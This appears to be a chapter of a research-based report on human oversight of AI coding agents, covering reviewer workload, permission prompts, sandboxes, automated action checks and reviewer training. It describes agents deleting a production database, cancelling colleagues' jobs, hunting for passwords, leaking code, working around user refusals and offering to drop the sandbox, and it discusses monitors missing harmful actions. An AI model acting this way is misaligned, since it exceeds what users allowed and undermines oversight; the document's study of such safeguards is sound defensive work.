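Breaks clearly make people feel better, but the evidence that they help people catch more faults is mixed. In Mackworth's experiments, observers who alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in detection. In 1959 Peter Colquhoun found a similar benefit from a five-minute rest midway through an hour of inspection.

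Results from office work are weaker. Patricia Albulescu and colleagues (2022) pooled 22 samples of people who took breaks of ten minutes or less. The breaks lowered fatigue by 0.35 standard deviations, so about 64 of every 100 people who took a break would be less tired than the average person who didn't. Performance improved by 0.16 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Demanding tasks may need longer breaks.

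European airports limit screeners to about 20 minutes at the X-ray screen before a break. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested this rule in 2020 and found that screeners' detection held steady over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks. Code reviewers also examine static material, so there is little support for limiting them to 20 minutes of reading diffs at a time.

Long days may do more harm than long spells, at least to checks that people can skip. Using records from 35 US hospitals, Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2015) found that staff compliance with hand-washing rules fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift and was higher after longer time off between shifts. Washing hands is easy, so the decline is more like a reviewer no longer opening files than a reviewer misreading them.

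### Rotation and shared shifts

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation policies to protect overseers' attention, and training to recognise fatigue. Switching from one kind of checking to another, such as from reading code to answering permission requests, is a poor substitute for rest, though rotation still seems sensible. Helton and Russell found in 2015 that people who rested partway through a monitoring task did better afterwards than those who spent the pause on a different task.

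Sharing a queue brings a more certain benefit. If two reviewers have separate queues and each has a load of 75%, a change takes 20 minutes on average. With a common queue, it takes about 11 minutes without either reviewer working faster, because one is less likely to be idle while the other has a backlog. However, each must know enough to review whatever comes next, and a specialist change may still have to wait for the specialist.

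Shared shifts can also protect people from interruptions. One person answers the agents' requests while another reads code, and later they swap. This avoids the divided attention that made people miss malfunctions in the flight simulator.

Hospital research suggests how much protecting reviewers from interruptions might help. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2010) watched 98 nurses give more than 4,000 doses of medicine. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Interruptions may not have caused all of the increase, since busy wards may have had more interruptions and more errors. In a later trial, some nurses wore "do not interrupt" vests while preparing medicines. Interruptions unrelated to the medicines fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses, but the nurses found the vests hot and cumbersome, and fewer than half wanted to keep them. A team that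 assigns one colleague to handle requests depends less on everyone else choosing not to interrupt.

### Lost context and boredom

Some knowledge disappears at every change of shift. The person who started an agent knows what they meant by the instruction, what they have already checked and which odd result they were about to look into. People lose track even when they don't hand over to anyone else. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues could not remember what they had told the agent in another window. Seven of the 14 developers interviewed kept written logs of decisions and results for this reason.

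A written handover helps. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals introduced a standard procedure for handing over patients. For an agent, a few lines are enough: the task, what the agent has changed, what a person has checked, and what remains doubtful. Changing shifts between items also helps, because a colleague who takes over a half-read diff either starts again or relies on an unfinished check.

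Too little load also causes problems. Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated drones for four hours, with something to do only every 10 to 30 minutes. The participants were distracted almost half the time. Some of the best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, so distraction doesn't always ruin performance. Still, a reviewer with only one reliable agent may stop monitoring it.

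It is better to fill a reviewer's idle time with other work than with more agents, because adding agents until the reviewer is busy would end the boredom but bring back the queue. Scheduling the other work in separate blocks keeps it from competing with review. Writing code suits developers well because it also maintains the knowledge they need for review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes a developer who occasionally rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

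Others in that study have agents check changes for obvious mistakes before a person sees them. This shortens each review and lowers the load. It also leaves the reviewer with rarer and subtler faults, which people are more likely to miss. The time saved should therefore not all go into running more agents.

### A week for a team of four

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, an invented software team, want to run four coding agents. Each agent finishes three changes an hour for six hours a day, so the four agents produce 72 changes a day. If the team allows five minutes to review each change and 1.5 minutes for repairs, the work takes 468 minutes a day.

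The team divides the day into four blocks of 90 minutes. In each block, two people review code from a shared queue, one answers the agents' requests and corrects agents that have gone astray, and one works without agents. This is Monday's plan:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 | Code review | Code review | Requests | Own work |
| 10:45–12:15 | Requests | Own work | Code review | Code review |
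| 13:15–14:45 | Code review | Code review | Own work | Requests |
| 15:00–16:30 | Own work | Requests | Code review | Code review |

Reviewers stop for ten minutes in the middle of each block, which leaves 80 minutes of reading. Nobody reviews code for two blocks in a row. The agents stop at 16:30, and the last half-hour of the day is for handover notes and anything left in the queue. On Tuesday and Thursday the two pairs swap columns, so the same people don't always get the last review of the day.

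The eight review slots provide 640 minutes, so the load is 468 ÷ 640, or 73%. If each agent also makes ten requests an hour and each request takes half a minute to judge, the person on request duty is busy for 20 minutes of every hour, which leaves time to correct agents and answer promptly.

Over a week, each person spends 15 hours on code review (including the short pauses), 7.5 on requests and 7.5 on their own work. The remaining five hours of a 35-hour week go on breaks between blocks and the end of the day. This is several times the supervision that Glean's respondents reported, and it supports only one agent per person. The earlier figure of three agents was for someone who only reviewed, took no breaks and never saw a fault come back. If the team found the week too draining, it could run two agents with one code reviewer per block and give everyone a second block of their own work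 each day.

If Dan is ill and the others cover only his request duty, six review slots remain, and the load rises to 98%. Switching off one agent brings it back to 73%. A simple rule for this team is to run no more agents than there are people at work.

Measuring the catch rate is a slow way to tell whether the load is too high. If the team plants faults in 3% of changes, it will collect only about 11 results a week and need some 30 weeks to compare two loads. It should therefore watch for earlier signs. The clearest is a queue that is still full at 17:00 on most days. Another is a drop in the minutes spent on each change when the changes are no smaller or simpler, particularly in the busiest hours. Reviewers may also start to skip their ten-minute pause or review code during their own-work block, which keeps the queue short and hides the problem from anyone who looks only at delays. Fatigue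 ratings that are higher on Friday morning than on Monday morning suggest that reviewers no longer have enough time in the evenings to recover.

None of these signs proves that reviewers are missing more faults, but the team can easily respond by switching off one agent for a week. If reviewers go back to spending more time on each change, they had been hurrying.

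## Choosing what needs human approval and how to present it

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan answer 40 permission requests an hour between them, and most of those requests probably don't need a person. Removing these would leave more time for the few that do, but removing the wrong ones would let an agent do serious damage without approval.

Commercial products offer little help with this choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user repeatedly or to leave decisions to an automated check that users could barely inspect or adjust. A team can do better by varying its approach according to the action.

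### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The sorting depends mainly on how much harm an action could do and whether the team could undo it.

An agent can act without approval when the possible harm is small or easy to reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that searches files and edits the project's code without any check, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files) lets people review and reverse the edits. Reading files is not always harmless, though, because if an agent reads a password, that can't be undone.

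Automated checks suit frequent actions that are usually harmless but occasionally damaging, such as running commands or installing packages. A person should make the decision when the harm would be serious and hard to undo, or when only the user knows what they meant.

Banning an action makes sense when the harm would be severe and ordinary work doesn't require it. In Anthropic's automatic mode, for example, the check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally. Many practitioners set similar limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it administrator rights, but only 23% would never let it delete files.

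The table sorts ten actions a coding agent might take while working on the web shop. A branch is a separate line of work on the code, and the shared repository is where the team stores all its code.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the team undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the project's source code | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Free |
| Edit the refund code on a separate branch | Wrong refunds, if the code goes live | Yes, with version control | Free, with output review before release |
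| Run the tests on a disposable copy of the project | Damage to the copy | Yes, by making a new copy | Free |
| Install a package that the project already lists | A broken build | Usually | Automated check |
| Install a package that nobody has mentioned | Unknown code runs on the machine | Only in part | Automated check, then a person if the result is unclear |
| Cancel a shared computing job whose name resembles the one the user gave | A colleague loses days of work | Only if the job saved its progress | Person |
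| Delete old branches from the shared repository | Colleagues lose unfinished work | Only if someone has a copy | Person |
| Change the structure of the live database | Lost orders | Only from a backup, without the newest orders | Person |
| Search for other passwords after a login fails | Access that nobody granted | No | Never |
| Publish a script from the private project on a public website | Confidential code leaks | No, because others may have copied it | Never |

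Four of these (the cancelled job, the branches, the passwords and the published script) are based on cases from Anthropic's internal incident log. Anthropic's automated check is meant to block all four. The job and the branches go to a person here because the user may well have wanted them gone, and a quick question would show whether they did.

Actions should be sorted by their effects, because a command's name is a poor guide to what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, filters that checked only a command's text had failed. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command does not stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. Telling the agent not to do something is an even weaker safeguard, and in 56 reports the agent did not follow instructions.

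Teams also tend to overestimate what they can undo. Among the incidents with a known outcome, 40% caused at least some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these rates are not typical, but they are still a good reason to test a backup before relying on it. Version control often leaves out large or private files, and an agent with access to its history folder can delete the history too.

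### Ways to remove requests

#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox limits which folders the agent can change and which servers it can contact, and that the same limits apply to any program the agent starts. The user gets an approval request only when the agent tries to cross the boundary.

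Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction would cut the team's 40 requests an hour to about six. The person on request duty would then spend about three minutes an hour on them instead of 20, or a little more if the remaining requests were harder to judge.

A sandbox can block routine work and still allow serious damage. Tests and builds often need files outside the sandbox, and when a command fails for this reason, some agents offer to rerun it without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. Even with it on, the agent can delete the whole project, because the project is inside the sandbox. Permission to contact a website is also broader than it looks, because it covers everything the site can do, including receiving uploads.

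The most damaging mistake is to put something valuable inside the agent's sandbox. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.

#### Allow-rules

An allow-rule lets the software run a certain kind of command without asking. A narrow rule, such as one for a code formatter, removes a repetitive request at little risk. A rule for every command that begins with "python" is riskier, though it looks similar, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start any other program.

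Anthropic's figures suggest that users drift towards broad allow-rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command (a text command that controls the computer) and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow almost as much. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The proportion of active users who let the agent run almost any command without approval was therefore either 48% or about 24%. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

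Wang and colleagues point out that permissions drift because each click on "always allow" widens the agent's access and nothing narrows it again. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every "python" command. One settings file let the agent start a second agent with no restrictions, without asking for approval.

Allow-rules would be safer if they expired after a month or covered only one folder. Anthropic's automatic mode suspends the broadest rules, so the commands they allowed go through the automated check.

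#### Approval of whole plans

Plan approval moves the decision to the start of the task. For the refund change, the agent might list the files it will edit, the package it will install and the tests it will run. Approving the list can replace later approval requests if the software treats those steps as authorised and still asks about anything else. Anthropic does not report how many requests this saves. Plan approval fails when the plan is vague or the agent departs from it, especially since some developers read the plan and then assume the agent followed it.

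Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. It is tempting to conclude that they read plans more carefully, and they may. But a plan bundles many decisions, and one objection is enough to reject it. If a plan had 16 steps and users objected to each with the same 3% probability, they would reject

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

of plans without reading any step more closely. Turning a plan down also costs little because the agent has not started work. Showing that people read plans better would take planted faults in both plans and single requests.

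#### Automated checks

A second AI model can check each proposed action and decide whether to let it run. Anthropic's version reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick filter first flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then re-examines the flagged actions, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

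When an automated check reviews an agent's actions first, very few questions reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the check, the agent would have asked the user about the other 720. The check approved 713 of them and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

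However, the check lets some harmful actions through. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had done more than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code.

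#### Rollback

Rollback lets the user review an agent's changes after the agent makes them. Zhong and colleagues' principle is to make changes reversible where possible and to ask in advance only where that isn't possible. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and applies them to the real files only when the user accepts the result. The agent can see what each command did and return to an earlier state. The system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo reading a secret.

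In 11 tasks, the agent received a routine command with a hidden destructive effect, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal result, but the user still had to decide whether to accept the changes. On 112 ordinary tasks, the agent needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, with the same success rate. OpenAI's agent also needed the user 0.4 times per task, because it relied on its sandbox.

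In these tests, software simulated the user and clicked "allow" whenever it could. The tests therefore show that rollback removes requests, but not that a person would notice the three remaining problems in a list of changed files. Rollback also covers only what the file system controls, so it can't undo an email, a payment or a change to somebody else's server.

### What people add to an automated check

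The table compares the testers' decisions on Anthropic's 1,053 dangerous commands with those of its automated check, which blocked 937 of them.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both this human check and the automated one would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only slightly more than the 89.0% for the automated check alone.

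The gain is so small partly because the testers were worse at catching the commands that the automated check missed. They refused 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If they had done equally well on both, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

Six extra catches would also take a lot of time. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra catch, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds per prompt.

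The result applies to people who click through prompts in the middle of other work. Their catch rate was even lower late in a session. A careful reviewer who caught 60% of the 116 missed commands would have raised the overall catch rate to about 96%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the automated check still missed 11%, but accepts that it works better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

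#### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check.

These percentages describe only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions in each mode the system flagged, and the comparison between modes depends on that share. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, then 10,000 sessions of each kind would include about six seriously harmful manual sessions (100 × 6.3%) and seven automatic ones (300 × 2.4%), and the automatic mode would look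 slightly worse.

Users also chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have preferred manual approval. Their mistakes would then have done more damage no matter who or what checked them. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it adds little evidence that the automated check caused the difference.

#### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. One reason is that a missed error can be expensive. Suppose a team changes its live database 200 times a year, and one harmful change a year gets past the automated check and costs $100,000. Reviewing every change for half an hour at $60 an hour would cost $6,000 a year, and a reviewer who caught half of the harmful changes would save an average of $50,000 a year.

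People can also correct the check's typical mistake, which is misjudging what the user agreed to, because the user knows this better than any model. For example, the developer knows whether "old branches" included her colleague's. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that some of the information needed to judge an action exists only in the user's head, so a better model cannot recover it from the instructions.

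These reasons support asking reviewers for a few well-prepared decisions, not going back to having them approve everything. They also hold only if the reviewer understands the request. Many office workers who use agents can't read shell commands, and Anthropic concluded that a fixed boundary is safer for them than an approval prompt.

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. This approach suits reversible work better than high-stakes changes.

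### Letting users write the rules

If people decide poorly during the work, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan tested this in the simulated-day experiment, which had 113 participants in three groups. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were unwanted.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group answered only the requests that an automated review passed on. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, and set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

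| | Every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent deciding, including rule-writing | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked a share of unwanted actions that was 20 percentage points lower than the share blocked by people who decided every action. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap of about 14 points between the rule-writers and the automated-review group could be due to chance. The time saved by having rules could also be due to chance.

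Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions without hindering any task, only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and an "allow" rule let the other 15 through.

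The rules therefore did little direct harm. If the rule-writers had denied requests as often as the people who decided every action, they would have blocked about 61% of unwanted actions, slightly more than those people did. It is unknown why the rule-writers approved more requests. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but people in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. Yan added 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment ended, although the gap was even larger among the original 16.

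The automated review sent people all seven unwanted actions for approval and only three of the others, so people should have refused most of the requests they saw. They still approved 46% of the unwanted actions. Removing harmless requests saved people time but did not make them noticeably more careful with the rest.

Narrower rules might work better than four broad categories. A user could allow messages to colleagues but require approval for new recipients, or allow purchases up to $20. Yan also suggests showing users examples of the requests they will have to answer if they choose "ask".

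### Presenting the remaining requests

Most permission prompts show commands, which are hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation but can run any code in the file. Zhong and colleagues saw OpenAI's agent produce commands of up to 330 characters for simple file operations. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents and flaws they studied.

A better prompt describes the effect of the command. For the old branches, it could show that the command would delete 14 branches from the shared repository, three of which contain work stored nowhere else and two of which belong to a colleague. It could also quote the user's instruction, "clean up old branches", and explain how to restore a branch. The user can judge this in seconds without knowing the command. The software should work out these facts without relying on the agent's summary, which may be wrong.

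An approval request should put the most important fact at the top, because many people only skim requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% of practitioners checked which file a request named and 25% focused on the command or title. The researchers propose that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how. A label such as "cannot be undone" should appear only when it is true, or people will learn to ignore it.

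#### Diffs and grouping

A diff shows directly how files change, and it works best when the software produces it from the actual changes. In the formatting example, the prompt would have shown the name of an ordinary tool, whereas a list of changes would have shown two deleted documents. Deletions and changes outside the project should come first, since they are easy to miss among 40 edited files.

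Grouping approvals replaces many small interruptions with one longer review and makes related changes easier to understand. But a reviewer can more easily miss one bad change among many good ones, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study whose 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to a single confirmation at the end. A sensible compromise is to keep irreversible actions separate and group reversible changes at natural stopping points. Each group should be small enough to read, and the reviewer should be able to reject one item without losing the others.

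#### Deliberate friction

Some decisions should take more effort than a click. Before an agent changes the live database, for example, the software could make the reviewer type the database's name or choose which backup to restore if the change fails. Choosing a backup is more useful, because people can copy a name without thinking about the consequences. Salerno and colleagues suggest extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, but did not test it.

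Users would soon respond to friction on every request out of habit, as they do to repeated warnings, and it would give them a reason to write broad allow-rules. For reversible actions, Yan proposes reducing friction with a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. Because the action can then happen without the user's approval, the countdown suits a calendar entry but not a payment.

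#### What a refusal covers

The word "deny" can be ambiguous. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent stopped asking for permission after several refusals but carried on. The developer felt that it had worked around the refusals. Agents often look for another way to do a task after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to one command. But a user who won't let an agent read a password file probably doesn't want it to find the password elsewhere. A prompt could therefore let the user refuse either this action alone or any action with the same effect.

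Hardly any of these designs have been tested to see whether they help reviewers catch more harmful requests. A team can run such a test by writing the same planted requests in the old and new formats and randomly assigning half of its reviewers to each. It should also compare false alarms, because a frightening prompt may just make people refuse more requests.

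## Feedback, practice and working conditions for reviewers

A clear request helps little if the reviewer no longer cares about the answer. Few researchers have followed reviewers long enough to see whether reviewing itself makes them stop caring. Faas and colleagues came closest in their study of the eight university tutors who read an AI assistant's chats for three months.

### A semester of reading chats

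The tutors also taught weekly statistics classes and marked exercises. At five chats a week each, they would have commented on about 480 chats over twelve weeks. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, so the tutors saw only a sample. One researcher sat in on their weekly meetings. The tutors answered four questionnaires and discussed the work in two workshops, after six and twelve weeks.

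The tutors found the load manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. They complained that the chats were repetitive, that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and that the task cut them off from the students. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". As the semester went on, they discussed the task less and less in their meetings.

The study sorted these experiences by five characteristics of good oversight work, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) adapted from a general model of job design. Stimulating work uses a variety of skills and seems worth doing. Mastery means that people understand the AI and their own role, and find out how well they are doing. Autonomous work gives them some choice of method and timing. Relational work connects them with colleagues and the people their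 decisions affect. Tolerable work keeps the workload and any conflicts between duties manageable.

The 2025 paper was based on workshops with 12 people with marking experience. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started re-marking every answer themselves, then decided this was inefficient. One participant who looked for undeserved full marks felt guilty about taking points away from students. Such guilt could make a reviewer lenient without tiring or overloading her.

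In week 9 of the tutors' semester, the researchers added five features to the review screen and changed the assistant's behaviour once.

| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors pick chats by features such as length | Valued it highly, because they could choose more interesting chats, but still found the task repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Showed a chat and a tutor's comment to all the tutors | Valued it highly, for the sense of community |
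| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own comments | Liked it, but wanted feedback sooner and more often |
| Save for later | Set a chat aside | Had little need of it; one tutor used it to collect chats to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Sent a one-way message to a student | Could correct a specific mistake, but felt little closer to students, who were anonymous and could not reply |
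| Change in the assistant's behaviour | Applied the tutors' comments by making explanations shorter and hints less revealing | Saw more point in the task, but still doubted that their later comments mattered |

Between the two workshops, seven of the eight tutors raised their ratings of mastery and the eighth did not change theirs. Ratings of connection to other people stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors praised peer sharing. The researchers suggest that sharing made the tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise involved. Ratings of tolerability fell slightly, perhaps because the end of the semester was busy anyway.

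All six changes were introduced together and the tutors used them for only about three weeks, so the ratings cannot show the effect of each change. The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so they may have enjoyed the task more without checking any better.

No screen design could have solved one of the tutors' problems, which was that nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to set the standard and take responsibility for it. Marta's insurance company has the same duty if it wants her to catch unfair refusals as well as wrong deadlines.

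### Planted faults with prompt feedback

Planted faults can train reviewers as well as test them. Some airport software projects a false threat onto the X-ray image of a bag and soon shows the screener the result. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe messages that appear when the screener catches a projected threat, misses one, or raises an alarm when the software has projected nothing.

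The best evidence that planting extra targets helps people find rare ones comes from four laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the last experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. They found 68.7% of the ordinary targets without planted targets and 74.4% with them. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students had not simply become more willing to report a target.

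The benefit was narrow. One of the two letters made up 80% of the planted targets, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the usual planted target but did not inspect more shapes overall, which may explain the narrow benefit. If this carries over to text, a stream of planted wrong deadlines would teach Marta to look at dates but would not improve her chance of noticing a missing right of appeal.

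In the last experiment, half of the students received no feedback, and planting targets helped them about as much as it helped the other half. Students with feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but this average includes the block with no planted targets, so the two groups may have differed in ability or motivation. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who never learn that they missed a target cannot use it to revise how common they think targets are.

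The gain may also be smaller at work. Planted targets made up a quarter of the displays in that block and doubled the share with a target, from 20% to 40%. Planting faults in 3% of Marta's replies would raise the share with a fault from 2% to about 5%. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that projected threats detected more threats than airports that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. This is encouraging, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

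Two or three planted faults a day, with a minute of feedback on each, would take Marta almost no time. Immediate feedback interferes with measuring her catch rate, so the team could give it most weeks and withhold it in weeks when they measure the rate.

The damage to trust may be greater. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that under EU rules, a screener whose score falls below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen. This gives screeners a reason to look for signs of a projected image instead of weapons, and in some images those signs are easy to spot. Screeners judged 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray to be flawed or unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

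Some American airport screeners interfered with the false images used to test them. Stefani (1999), in *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment*, found that machine operators at two airports had learned passwords meant for supervisors. At one airport, operators sometimes switched the images off. Once they changed the setting from about one image in 50 bags, at unpredictable intervals, to exactly one in every three, so they could know when the next would come. The airport was supposed to have changed the password after the first warning, but the auditors found the old one still working when they returned. The aviation authority planned to judge screening companies by their operators' scores on these tests, which gave the companies a motive to tolerate the interference. The audit does not establish why the operators did it.

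A team that plants faults to teach reviewers should not use individual scores to decide pay or discipline, and should restrict who can change the settings.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become less able to judge the result. They then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. If the agent's developer treats their quick approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that people approve even faster.

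The shortcuts are well documented, since developers who oversee agents described them to Dhanorkar and colleagues. The training loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop. It is plausible because developers train models on people's ratings, but nobody has shown that tired reviewers have made an agent's work harder to check.

Most evidence of skill loss comes from people who used AI in their own work, rather than people who reviewed an agent's work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The drop is worrying for anyone who expects a reviewer to take over from an agent, but the study was a before-and-after comparison,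 so changes in patients or workload may explain some of it.

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the group without it averaged 67%.

Reviewers may also learn from reviewing. Several of the tutors said they learned from reading the chats, and one used them to reflect on how to help students. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because a tutor who learns from the assistant may start to judge answers the same way and stop noticing its characteristic mistakes. Whether reviewing preserves or erodes skill probably depends on whether the reviewer works out her own answer.

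Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts in several steps that the user must follow and authorise. They also cite growing numbers of people who report trouble concentrating, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The difference between the tools is real, but neither the reports nor the study shows that these people became worse at catching an agent's faults, or that the effect lasts.

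Better explanations and logs do not seem to be enough to solve the problem. Explanations can be wrong or lead the reviewer to settle on an opinion too early, and no display prevents exhaustion after a long session. For example, the dashboard that helped developers run more agents did not make them feel significantly more in control.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes future progress, that rules require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences can reward output that people like but should not trust. A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that as human skill declines, it may be sensible to stop relying on it for frequent, simple approvals, because Anthropic's automated check already caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The argument for preserving skill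 is strongest for decisions where human judgment still matters, such as whether to approve a change to a live database.

#### Practice without AI

As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Aviation research offers some guidance on what to practise. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had survived years of automation fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was. This suggests that reviewers should practise making the decisions a task requires more than the manual work of carrying it out.

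If Marta wrote five replies a day herself at ten minutes each, she would spend 50 minutes on them, in which she could have checked about 12 of the agent's replies at four minutes each. It would take less time to decide some claims before opening the agent's draft. She might note whether the company should pay, how much, and by when the customer can appeal, then compare her answer with the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording a view first because it keeps the agent's answer from influencing the reviewer's. They also warn that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. No study has yet shown how much practice a reviewer of agents needs, so a team should start with a small amount and check whether catch rates drop.

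#### Training on the agent's typical faults

Letting people encounter an agent's mistakes seems to work better than only warning them about the mistakes, which does little by itself. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with help from an automated adviser. Those who saw some of the adviser's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. This fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers caught more defects after seeing the ones they had missed.

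An hour a month on recent incidents would be a reasonable start. Marta's team could look at a wrong deadline, a missing paragraph and a payment taken from the wrong file, and discuss how somebody might have spotted each one. The examples need to be varied because the benefit in Becker and colleagues' experiments was narrow. This training can also make people overly suspicious, so the team should watch the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

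#### Showing what a correction changed

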